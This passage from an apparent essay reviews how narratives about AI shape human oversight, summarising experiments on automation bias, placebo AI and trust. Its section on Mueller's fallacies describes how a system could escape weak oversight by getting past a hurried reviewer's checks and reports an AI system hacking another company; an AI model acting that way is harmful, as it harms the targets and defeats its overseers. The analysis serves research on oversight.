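The distraction argument is that legislators, journalists and researchers have limited time, so the more they spend on a future superintelligence, the less they have for the systems already used to refuse people loans and benefits. A related argument is that critics who warn about superintelligence make people believe in it more.

Vinsel (2021), in *You're Doing It Wrong*, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims and adds a warning. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, relays an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta persuades investors that it is developing technology, which Doctorow calls a "mind-control ray", with an amazing power to make people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control people's minds repeats its sales pitch. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI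 Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to predictions that AI will wipe out humanity.

The distraction argument assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. This is true of a committee that can hold only ten hearings a year. But people's worry isn't limited in the same way, and somebody who starts to worry about superintelligence may worry more about facial recognition too. Researchers have tested this in surveys. Some controls also address both kinds of danger, since an outside evaluator with access to a system can look for discrimination as well as dangerous abilities.

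Distraction is most plausible where people must choose what to work on. A researcher who spends three years on superintelligence can't spend them on software that wrongly flags people for benefit fraud. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises Vinsel's 2024 complaint that academics who denounce the harm technology does often study the latest "emerging" technologies, which few people use yet, instead of those that hurt people now.

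Criticism is criti-hype only if the original claim was inflated. The philosopher Intemann (2020) points out that exaggeration can mislead people about a technology's risks as well as its benefits. But if a system really can break into a bank, a critic who warns about it is telling the truth, even if the warning also pleases the maker's shareholders. Critics therefore have to find out what a system can do before they decide how worried to be.

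### Fear as a reason to check

A story about dangerous machines could instead make people more vigilant, because they would expect an error to cost more. If the insurer's manager thinks an error could cost 5,000 pounds rather than 500, she will want to keep full-strength review whenever the error rate is above about 0.17%, rather than 1.7%.

People are also naturally more inclined to engage with threatening news, according to the science writer Matthew Hutson, who is quoted in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. The article also cites an analysis of British coverage from early 2023, in which only 13% of headlines were about positive uses of AI. If alarmed voters ask for controls, politicians have a reason to supply them. The AI Kill Switch Act fits this pattern, as does the US government's promise to contain nuclear power.

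However, fear may instead lead people to hand control to a small group. Csernatoni and colleagues argue that apocalyptic and religious stories about AI give technology elites the power to set political and moral priorities, which centralises control and weakens democratic debate. If the public comes to think that only a few experts can handle the technology safely, outsiders who might have checked those experts lose their access.

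Fear may also make people race, since danger can be used as an argument against delay. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones.

The stories may instead lead people to give up on oversight. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that a frightening message leads people to protect themselves only if they also believe they can do something effective. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, for example by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. On this theory, a frightening story about an all-powerful AI should discourage oversight, because nobody can check a machine that can do anything. A story about a dangerous machine that people can still switch off should produce more oversight.

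None of these reactions makes checking impossible. A government in an arms race still doesn't want weapons that fire on its own soldiers, and a law can restrict access to a dangerous system while letting independent inspectors in. Fear makes people demand action but doesn't determine which action they take, so whoever has a practical proposal ready when the public is frightened can have a lot of influence.

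### Does the danger depend on omnipotence?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argued in 2025 that the idea of AGI rests on three fallacies. The first, which he calls unlimited generality, is the belief that machine intelligence can extend to every task. The second, anthropomorphism, is the belief that machines will have goals of their own and a wish to survive, as people do. The third, omnipotence, is the belief that superior intelligence will give a machine unlimited power over the physical world. If these beliefs are false, governments that design their laws around AGI are preparing for something that won't happen.

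Bender offers some support for the idea that AI seems more general than it is. She points out that the label "AI" covers separate systems that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate text and match faces, and that using one name creates the illusion of a single flexible learner. A manager who reads about an AI success in biology may then think more highly of her claims software, although the two systems have almost nothing in common. Bender's point applies less well to modern chatbots, since a single chatbot can translate a letter and write a program.

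Mueller's objection to omnipotence is stronger. A machine that could outthink every general would still need electricity, factories and time. But a system can escape weak oversight without being all-powerful. It only has to be good at one relevant task, such as finding security flaws, and get past the checks it faces, which may be one tired reviewer with twenty seconds per case. It doesn't need a wish to survive either, because a program can do harm by pursuing its assigned target in a way its makers forgot to forbid. OpenAI's technology hacked another company in July 2026, which can be explained without assuming it was omnipotent.

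Mueller could accept all this and fairly call it a computer security problem for which OpenAI is responsible, but he would then be conceding that OpenAI's systems need checking. His argument counts against laws built around a godlike machine, but it is not a reason for a manager to relax her checks on the program she already has.

### Rehak and "normal technology"

Rehak and *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) both reject predictions that AI will bring salvation or extinction. They argue, in different ways, that people should treat AI as a technology they can govern.

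Rehak is mainly concerned with responsibility. When people say that an AI system "decided" something, they overlook the company or public authority that chose its purpose and put it to use. He also denies that AI can settle political questions neutrally. Engineers can use software to predict factory breakdowns because everyone there wants fewer of them, but nobody can use it to make "better" political decisions until people agree on what "better" means. Reaching that agreement is the political problem they hoped to avoid. This matters for oversight because a reviewer who catches every error may still be enforcing a goal that nobody outside the company agreed to.

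Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is largely a forecast. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both transformed the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the development of products and their spread through society. He stresses that a model can do well in tests without leading to a useful product. If the effects of AI arrive slowly, institutions have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, which is nearly the reverse of the story that humans will be unneeded. They recommend resilience, meaning the ability to absorb failures and recover from them. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

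"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to general-purpose technologies like electricity. Rehak calls the term "general-purpose technology" misleading marketing when applied to AI, because judging whether a system's answer is useful takes a lot of knowledge of the context. The dispute is partly about words, since electricity has thousands of uses and people still need electricians. Rehak's observation is a good argument for human review whichever term we use.

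Rehak also describes language models as narrow systems that recombine text statistically and for which truth is not a relevant criterion. That description is hard to reconcile with recent results on extremely difficult mathematics problems. But his argument about responsibility doesn't depend on it, because a company is equally responsible for its system however capable the system is.

New test results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less, because they already expect a long delay between AI being able to do something and people using it for that. Their argument is weakest where it infers that AI will be easy to control because its effects will be slow. *AI is not normal technology* calls it a non sequitur to conclude from gradual impact that AI is normal. Slow adoption limits how many people depend on a technology, but a single system in one laboratory can do serious harm before anyone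 has bought it.

Their argument also doesn't justify opposing laws against the present harms of generative AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation, as a review on the legal website Jotwell points out.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI is normal technology" is a prescription as well as a description and a prediction. They offer another story about AI in the hope that people will treat the technology differently. A manager who believed this story would have her claims program inspected regularly and keep someone on hand who knows how to fix it, as she does for the boiler.

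### What each mechanism predicts

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, and vigilance could cancel out the others. A change in the total amount of checking would therefore not show which mechanism was responsible. But researchers can test a more specific prediction for each one.

| Mechanism | What we should see if it works | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Enchanted determinism | People check a system less if they hear that it is superhuman and inexplicable than if they hear only that it is superhuman | The mystery makes no difference, or makes people check more |
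| Inevitability | People who come to believe that nobody can stop AI support fewer rules, including rules on its use | They support as many rules on its use as before, or more |
| Self-fulfilling expectations | Firms with high hopes for AI cut reviewers' time and training before the software improves, and reviewers then catch a smaller share of errors | The cuts follow measured improvements, or reviewers go on catching the same share |
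| Distraction | People who hear about superintelligence give present harms a lower priority | Concern about both rises, or concern about present harms stays the same |
| Criti-hype | Critics' warnings make people think a product is more capable than it is | The warnings leave estimates of its ability unchanged or make them more accurate |
| Vigilance | People who hear that AI is dangerous demand stricter controls and check more closely, especially if they think the controls can work | They worry more but check no more closely and demand no new controls |

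## Experiments that change what people are told about an AI system

A reviewer may trust a program because she has heard that it is brilliant or because it has worked well for her. To separate these causes, experimenters keep the system the same and change only how they describe it. If people given different descriptions then believe or do different things, and there are enough people to rule out chance, the description must have caused the difference.

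Experiments are therefore good evidence on whether a description changes beliefs, but weaker evidence on oversight, because no one in the experiments below was asked to look for a system's mistakes.

### Leaving a dollar behind

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether people defer to an AI's prediction of their behaviour. They recruited 1,305 online participants for four experiments based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

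A participant sees two boxes. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only Box B. Before she chooses, she reads that an AI system has already predicted her choice. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that she would take only Box B, and it is empty if the AI predicted that she would take both. She doesn't know the prediction, and nothing she does can change what is in Box B.

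| What the AI predicted | She takes both boxes | She takes only Box B |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B, so it contains $3 | $4 | $3 |
| Both boxes, so Box B is empty | $1 | $0 |

Taking both boxes pays exactly one dollar more in either row, so someone who takes only Box B gives up a guaranteed dollar and gets nothing in return.

There is still an argument for leaving the dollar. If the AI predicts well, people who take only Box B will usually find $3 in it, and people who take both boxes will usually find Box B empty. Philosophers call this evidential reasoning, because it treats a person's choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. In causal reasoning, only what the choice can change matters, so a person should take both boxes. Philosophers still disagree about which is right, so Naito and Shirado don't call it irrational to leave the dollar.

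The AI in these experiments made no predictions, and in Study 1 the program always put $3 in Box B. Half of the 200 participants saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor and read that an AI had predicted their choice. The other half saw a wheel that supposedly filled the box at random. In the AI group, 41% left the dollar, compared with 26% in the wheel group (p = 0.025, meaning a gap this large would be unusual if the description made no difference).

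Some of the 601 participants in Study 2 first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot instructed to make them feel "Understood" and "Predicted" and to finish by claiming to know what they would do next. Others saw only the label "AI". The chat made no detectable difference. Of the people who had chatted, 42% left the dollar, compared with 45% of those who had seen only the label. With a random generator, 15.3% left it, whether or not they had tried the generator first.

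Across both studies, the odds of leaving the dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). If 15.3% of people would otherwise leave it, that ratio raises the share to about 38%, which is less than 3.39 times as many people. The pooled figure averages two rather different results, since the ratio was about 2 in Study 1 and above 4 in Study 2. The AI groups behaved much the same in both studies, but when chance determined what was in the box, people left the dollar more often in Study 1 than in Study 2.

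About 43% of people in the AI groups left the dollar, so the average loss per person in those groups was 43 cents. That is 10.7% of the $4 each could have had if Box B was always full, and 42.9% of the $1 if it was always empty.

### Belief in the predictor

In Study 2, participants estimated how often the predictor would match their choice in 100 attempts. Their average estimate was about 62 for the AI and 50 for the random generator, although nobody had given them figures for the AI's accuracy. The description changed what they believed about this particular system.

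It is less clear that this belief made them leave the dollar. If the AI is right with probability p, then under evidential reasoning Box B alone is worth 3p dollars and both boxes are worth 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars, so Box B alone is worth more only if p is above two-thirds. At the average participant's estimate of 62%, Box B alone is worth $1.86 and both boxes are worth $2.14, so the average participant didn't trust the AI enough for this reasoning to favor leaving the dollar. Participants who left the dollar also gave about the same estimate of the AI's accuracy as those who took it.

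Naito and Shirado explain the difference by what they call internal coherence, a tendency to act as one expects to act. A coherent person who expects to take only Box B sees her choice as closely tied to the prediction. They didn't measure this tendency directly but estimated it from the choices they wanted to explain, using one value for everyone in the AI groups and another for everyone in the random groups. Their model combining causal and evidential reasoning fitted the data only slightly better than one with evidential reasoning alone.

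Some participants may have been confused, even though all of them had passed a comprehension check. One who left the dollar expected the AI to predict a preference for the guaranteed dollar and explained, "so I chose the other option". If the AI had predicted that, Box B was empty and the participant would have earned nothing. Confusion may also explain why some people left the dollar when Box B was filled at random, since the evidential argument doesn't apply there.

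Ignorance of AI is a less likely explanation. People who scored higher on AI literacy (awareness, use and evaluation of AI) left the dollar more often (p = 0.011), as did people who liked taking risks (p = 0.003). General attitudes to AI and beliefs about free will made no difference. The analyses were exploratory, and the literacy score came from a questionnaire, so it partly reflects how well people think they understand AI. Still, a course on AI may not make staff less deferential to it.

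### After the prediction fails

In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each. For about half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. The share of this group who left the dollar fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the last one, twice the 15.3% in Study 2's random groups (p = 0.003).

Naito and Shirado describe this as an effect that persists after five failed predictions in a row. Only participants who left the dollar every time saw five failures, because the AI's prediction was correct for anyone who took both boxes, and even they had seen only four when they made their final choice. The comparison with Study 2 is also imperfect, since the random groups played only once. With practice, those groups might also have left the dollar less often, which would make the real gap larger.

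The AI's accuracy across all participants rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, though it never changed its predictions. Many people who found Box B empty learned to take both boxes, as the AI had predicted. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that the AI was getting better at predicting people's choices. The insurer's manager makes a similar mistake when her reviewers stop reporting errors and she credits the program.

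### Human experts had a larger effect

Study 3 had 303 participants and replaced the boxes with three imaginary situations. In one, a company has already interviewed you and decided whether to offer you a job. It makes offers only to candidates who it predicts won't interview elsewhere. An equally attractive company now invites you to an interview. Going can't change the first company's decision, and the question is whether you would go.

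Some people turned the interview down, which is equivalent to leaving the dollar. The other two situations involved a coupon for mobile data and a choice of freelance jobs. Across all three, people gave up the extra option in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one, and 36.6% when a human expert had. The odds of giving it up were 1.67 times as high with the human expert as with the AI (p = 0.032). Participants earned the same fee whatever they answered, so these results show what people say they would do.

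The result for human experts counts against attributing the effect to a special faith in AI. Studies 1 and 2 compared an AI that made predictions with a device that made none, so they can't show whether people were responding to the AI or to the idea that somebody had predicted their choice. Study 3 suggests that the prediction matters more. Naito and Shirado group AI with earlier predictive authorities such as oracles and prophets.

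The task also measures deference to a prediction, which is different from oversight. Participants had no output to inspect and no power to overrule the AI. A person who left the dollar could still review a disputed insurance claim carefully. The experiments are more relevant to the people whom a system judges. Naito and Shirado didn't test appeals, but someone who assumes that an AI has already predicted she will lose an appeal may not bother to make one, and the organisation will then lose a chance to find its error.

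### Help from an AI that did nothing

Several researchers have studied the placebo effect of AI by promising people help that didn't exist. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to rearrange jumbled letters into English words. They told some participants that a system would adjust the difficulty to suit them, but everyone got the same puzzles in random order.

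In their first experiment, they analysed 255 people. Everyone read all three of these descriptions, and the researchers then told each person which one applied to her:

- Nothing would adjust the puzzles.
- The puzzles would become easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers.
- An AI would watch them through a webcam, estimate their stress from their heart rate and facial expressions, and choose suitable puzzles.

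People who heard that their own puzzles would respond to mistakes expected to do better than people who expected no help (r = 0.24, p = 0.001, where r is 0 for no effect and 1 for the largest possible). The webcam story had a smaller effect, which could have been chance (r = 0.135, p = 0.086). Campolo and Crawford's theory of enchanted determinism might lead us to expect the opposite, since the webcam system was more mysterious. But the difference between the two stories wasn't statistically significant, so this is at most a hint that people put more faith in a system they can follow.

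Neither story improved performance. People solved 70.6% of the puzzles when they expected no help, 71.1% when they expected the system to respond to mistakes, and 67.6% when they expected the webcam AI. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

In a second experiment, each of 75 people did 40 puzzles supposedly with the webcam AI and 40 without it. This time the story raised their expectations, and they expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the AI and 21 without. They solved about 24 either way. Doing the puzzles made them less confident in general, but they still thought they had done better with the AI (r = 0.45).

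If a manager asks her staff whether a new program helps them, they could therefore say yes even if it does nothing. She would learn more by comparing their work with and without it.

Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected a larger benefit from the AI tended to do better with it (r = 0.28). This might mean that a strong enough belief improves performance. But people who got the AI in the second half might have correctly expected to do better because they had practiced. The description changed people's expectations but not their average score.

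### When the description is bad

If praise raises expectations, criticism might lower them. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tested this with 64 people in a laboratory in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*. A letter appeared on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants had to say which of two letters it was. They did this 200 times with an AI supposedly active and 200 times with it inactive. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let the AI measure their stress and adjust the pace.

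There was no AI in either group, but the researchers told 31 participants that the system was "cutting-edge", "reliable" and "safe", and had improved earlier users' performance. They told the other 33 that it was "unreliable" and "risky", and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed.

Both groups thought the AI would improve their scores. Their estimates from before and after the task averaged about 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. The description made no detectable difference to these estimates, but with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Afterwards, though, people who had read the good description were more inclined to agree that the AI had made the task easier (4.19 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.36).

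Performance changed slightly on this task, unlike on the word puzzles. When the AI was supposedly active, people took 604 milliseconds on average to answer and got 90.1% right, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4% when it wasn't. Kloft and colleagues interpret this as a placebo effect. But only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, and the effect was no weaker among the doubters, although a placebo ought to work less well on people who doubt it. Perhaps people just tried harder when they read on the screen that a system was monitoring them.

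The researchers then gave the bad description to 90 people online. About half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, while the rest could continue whatever they answered. Those who could continue whatever they answered expected about 20 more correct answers with the AI than without it. Those who had to understand the description expected about 3 more, which was indistinguishable from no difference. Both groups still expected the AI to make them faster and improve their overall performance.

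A warning that users can click past may therefore have very little effect, and even one they have to understand may not be enough. The participants seem to have already had a favourable view of AI, and a paragraph about one bad system didn't change it. That view may have come from stories about AI, or from years of using search engines and translation programs that work.

### Caring and manipulative chatbots

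*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that changed the motive people attributed to a chatbot. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people spent about half an hour with a mental health chatbot to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about its users' well-being, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them.

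Of the people who read that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 44% of those who read that it was manipulative. This resembles the result with the sham AI, where a hostile description had little effect on expectations. The researchers suggest that a warning made people form their own opinion instead of adopting the one they had just read.

About half the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its trustworthiness at 5.13 if they had read that it was caring, 4.59 if they had read that it had no motives, and 3.81 if they had read that it was manipulative (p = 0.0005). The gap between caring and manipulative was about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call large. They also rated its mental health advice as more effective if they thought it was meant to care about them,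 although the chatbot was the same.

The other half talked to a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. They rated its trustworthiness at about 2 whatever they had read, and the small differences between groups could easily be due to chance. ELIZA was repetitive and often made no sense, so people learned more from using it for half an hour than they could from any description. Stories about AI may therefore have the most influence when a system performs well enough to make them believable. Most of the chatbots people use in 2026 fit that condition much better than ELIZA did.

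The description may also have changed the chatbot's behaviour. Participants who decided the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative wrote more negative messages as the conversation went on, and its replies became more negative too. A suspicious tester could therefore get worse behaviour from the same system than a trusting tester would. The causation may partly run the other way, though, since a conversation that went badly would give a participant reason to think the chatbot was manipulative.

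Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed that a single sentence about a chatbot's motives can change how much people trust it. The sentence didn't describe what the chatbot could do, and a person can trust a chatbot's intentions without thinking it is accurate. The experiment asked people for ratings and did not count how often they followed bad advice.

### Feeling small

The story that humans are becoming unneeded works partly by making people doubt themselves. Karataş and Cutright (2023) proposed a similar mechanism in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. They argued that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans are fallible, so they rely less on human advice and become more willing to consider advice from an AI.

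They reported eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants. The decisions concerned entertainment, food, mutual funds and dental procedures. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from the Fuqua School of Business, also lists romantic partners. They tested whether people accept AI because it seems as mysterious as God, and found no support for that. They also used data on 53,563 people in 21 countries to show that the pattern extended to automated financial advisers. Countries differ in many ways besides religion, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment.

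Cutright suggested that businesses could use subtle reminders of human smallness to make customers more open to AI recommendations. If such reminders work, a speech about the insignificance of human judgement might make people accept automated advice even without praising machines.

But other researchers couldn't reproduce the effect. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists effect sizes (r) of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of the experiments and records the replication as failed. An r of 0.03 means that the reminder of God accounted for less than a thousandth of the variation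 in people's answers.

Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they say they can't identify why the published effects may not have replicated. In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) proposed that the effect depends on how well participants follow the instructions and on their existing attitudes to AI. That is possible, since someone who skips the task of thinking about God is unlikely to be affected by it. But after a failed replication, researchers can nearly always find a condition that might explain it. Until someone specifies these conditions in advance and finds the effect again, the original result is a poor basis for claims about oversight.

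*Feeling powerful and less emotional* reports three studies in which people who felt more powerful were less averse to AI services in medicine, finance and dating. The proposed explanation is that power makes people rely less on emotion. Feeling small and feeling powerful could each make people more accepting of AI, for different reasons, but this result also makes it hard to argue that feeling small is the main cause.

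Cutright also said that religious people generally prefer AI recommendations more than other people do. *God or the machine* (2026) found evidence that people who are more religious have more negative attitudes to AI, including in a sample of 411 religious Americans. This makes the marketing advice look risky, but it doesn't refute the original experiments, because a person's faith is different from a momentary reminder of God.

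### The label "AI"

In some experiments, researchers change only who is supposedly doing a job. *AI assessment changes human behavior* examines how people behave when they think an AI rather than a human will assess them. In one study, participants thought an AI would give more weight to analytical qualities than a human assessor would (5.79 on average compared with 4.19, a very large difference of 1.23 standard deviations). People who expected an AI to assess them also reported approaching the task more analytically and less intuitively.

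Four further studies with 1,424 people gave consistent results. They covered college admissions and job applications, and varied the wording between "AI" and "algorithm". Some relied on people's own accounts of how they approached the task, which may differ from what they actually did.

This makes such a system harder to check. Suppose an employer tests hiring software on last year's applications, which were written for a human reader, and finds that it chooses well. If this year's applicants know that software will read their letters, they may play down their imagination and stress their logic. The software would then be choosing from applications unlike the ones in the test, so the employer would need to test it again after announcing its use.

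Most of the descriptions in these experiments concerned one system, whereas politicians and company heads tell stories about AI in general. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* comes closer to testing one of those stories. In its final experiment, 1,400 people read about either three advances in AI or three advances in other sciences, matched by field. Reading about AI reduced religious conviction more than reading about the other sciences did. A few short texts about AI's progress may therefore be able to shift a belief that seems to have little to do with software. However, the researchers were studying religion and did not examine whether the same readers would check a program less.

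### An experiment that counts the checks

None of these researchers told people that a system was more or less capable and then recorded how often they checked or overruled it. An experimenter could do so by giving three groups of reviewers the same insurance claims and the same program's decisions on them, some of which are wrong. She could tell the first group that the program performs about as well as an average clerk, the second that it outperforms every expert, and the third that it outperforms every expert in ways nobody can explain. Comparing the last two groups would test whether reviewers check a program less when they are told nobody can explain its performance, as enchanted determinism implies.

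The researcher would have to record which files people opened, how many wrong decisions they corrected, and how many right decisions they changed to wrong ones. Counting only corrections would be misleading, because someone who reversed every decision would correct every error but also make every right decision wrong.

She would also need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of errors caught, if each person saw one error. That is more than ten times the size of the groups that read good and bad descriptions of the sham AI.

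The error rate would be difficult to choose. At a realistic 3%, a reviewer would see about one mistake in every 33 claims, and many online participants would be bored by then. If the experimenter makes a third of the program's decisions wrong to save time, reviewers will soon notice that it is bad and ignore what she told them about it, much as people ignored what they were told about ELIZA. One solution is to make the first 30 decisions correct and then plant a single serious error. When reviewers reached the error, nothing would yet have contradicted the description, and they would have about as much reason to be bored as people who review claims for a living.

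## Whether people who trust a system more check it less

A reviewer who believes that a program is nearly always right has less reason to check it. Several research teams have tested whether people behave this way. They measured how much participants trusted an AI system, or how often they followed it. They did not ask which stories about AI participants had heard, so their results can show whether belief affects checking, but not where the belief came from.

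It is hard to establish whether trusting an AI system more makes people check it less. An easy task can make people trust the system and also leave them little to check, so more trust and less checking can occur together without one causing the other. People may also overstate how much they check.

### What workers report

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot at least once a week. The workers gave 936 examples of using these tools at work. Those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking about its output, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). Those with more confidence in their own skills reported more critical thinking, including more effort to verify and refine the AI's answers.

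This result fits the claim that trust reduces checking, but it also fits a more reassuring explanation. A worker who has checked fifty summaries and found no mistakes has good reason both to trust the program and to check the next fifty less closely. The survey recorded confidence and effort at the same time, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The study also relied on people's own accounts of their thinking, so someone who is proud of her skills may remember checking more carefully than she did. Less critical thinking overall doesn't necessarily mean less checking, because Lee and colleagues found that generative AI shifts people's thinking towards verifying information and fitting the answers into their work.

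### Trust and the intention to check

In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 students in Milan directly about checking. Most were in computer science and engineering. Each student watched seven short videos of everyday tasks and inspected an AI's answers to questions about the order of events. After each answer, they rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, then chose what they would do with a similar video: refuse the AI's help, use its output but check it independently, or leave the job to the AI.

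When a student's trust was one point above her own average, the odds that she would choose a more hands-off option were about 15 times as high (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). This compares each student with herself, so the result can't be explained by some students being more trusting than others. But students rated their trust just before choosing, and may have wanted their two answers to agree.

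The counts give a more complicated picture than the odds.

| Trust rating | Refuse the AI's help | Use it and check | Leave it to the AI | Total choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 88 (50%) | 84 (48%) | 3 (2%) | 175 |
| 3 | 26 (17%) | 109 (71%) | 18 (12%) | 153 |
| 4 | 0 (0%) | 37 (58%) | 27 (42%) | 64 |

Students with fairly high trust planned to check more often than students with low trust, because many of the distrustful students would not have used the AI at all. The highest trust rating was the only one at which a large share planned to stop checking, and even there they were a minority. More trust may therefore lead sceptics to start using the AI and checking it, but lead people who already check it to stop. These were all intentions, since no student handed a video over to the AI.

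### Following wrong advice

Researchers can observe behaviour by giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) did this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

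The researchers also told some participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that it was "still undergoing testing". This comes closer to testing the effect of stories than the experiments with sham AI helpers, because the researchers changed what people believed about a system's competence and recorded what they did with its advice.

The description had a small effect. People changed their answers 1.7 percentage points more often when they read that the AI was well tested, and 1.6 points more often when they read the same about the human analyst. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce differences of this size in so large a sample. People changed their answers in 23% of rounds overall, so their decisions depended mostly on other things.

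The description of the AI mainly affected people who already had above-average trust in AI. If their trust caused this, a general story about brilliant machines could make a vendor's claim about one product more persuasive by raising trust in AI. But the researchers didn't assign people's levels of trust, so some other difference between people may explain the pattern.

People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. The estimated chance that someone would change their answer after advice from the AI was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

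It is less clear that the people in the middle relied on the AI too much. The study counts a changed answer the same way whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in their five practice rounds, about what they would have scored by tossing a coin. It is sensible to replace a guess with a well-tested system's recommendation, even if the system turns out to be wrong.

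Horowitz and Kahn also conclude that people with a more positive attitude to AI rely on it more, but their regressions don't clearly support this. With other factors held constant, people who felt more positive about AI changed their answers slightly less often in all four models, and the result was statistically significant at the 5% level in only one.

### Cadets who liked AI and doubted it

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the people from the earlier sample.

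The cadets were more excited about AI than the public and saw more benefits in it, but they were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. The public agreed that AI is more accurate by a margin of 27 percentage points, while the cadets disagreed by a margin of 7 points. People can therefore be enthusiastic about a technology and still examine what it produces.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%. People who can recognise the aircraft themselves need advice less, whatever they think of the adviser. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took part in 2025, three years after the public and well after the release of ChatGPT.

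Participants' scores for general attitudes to AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The estimate was close to zero, but too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction. This counts against the simplest version of the second link, in which people who are impressed by AI in general stop noticing its mistakes.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when they read that it wasn't, while members of the public of the same age hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, but the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. People who sensibly give weight to evidence of testing will also be misled by false claims of it.

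Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite error, with both groups rejecting correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is probably misleading. It is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and only about half of that advice was correct, so it would mean that people rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count most likely includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

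### Beliefs about one system

General attitudes may predict so little because people act on a narrower belief about how accurate a particular system is. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured that belief repeatedly in 240 participants. They used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, and its accuracy differed by task. In each of 7,200 rounds, a participant either accepted the AI's output or did the task themselves. Their choice depended mainly on how accurate they thought the AI was.

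As people saw the AI succeed or fail, they adjusted these beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under probability theory. If the evidence should have lowered someone's estimate from 90% to 70%, she would have ended up at about 80%.

They also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. A person whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy at grammar shows little about its knowledge of hotels.

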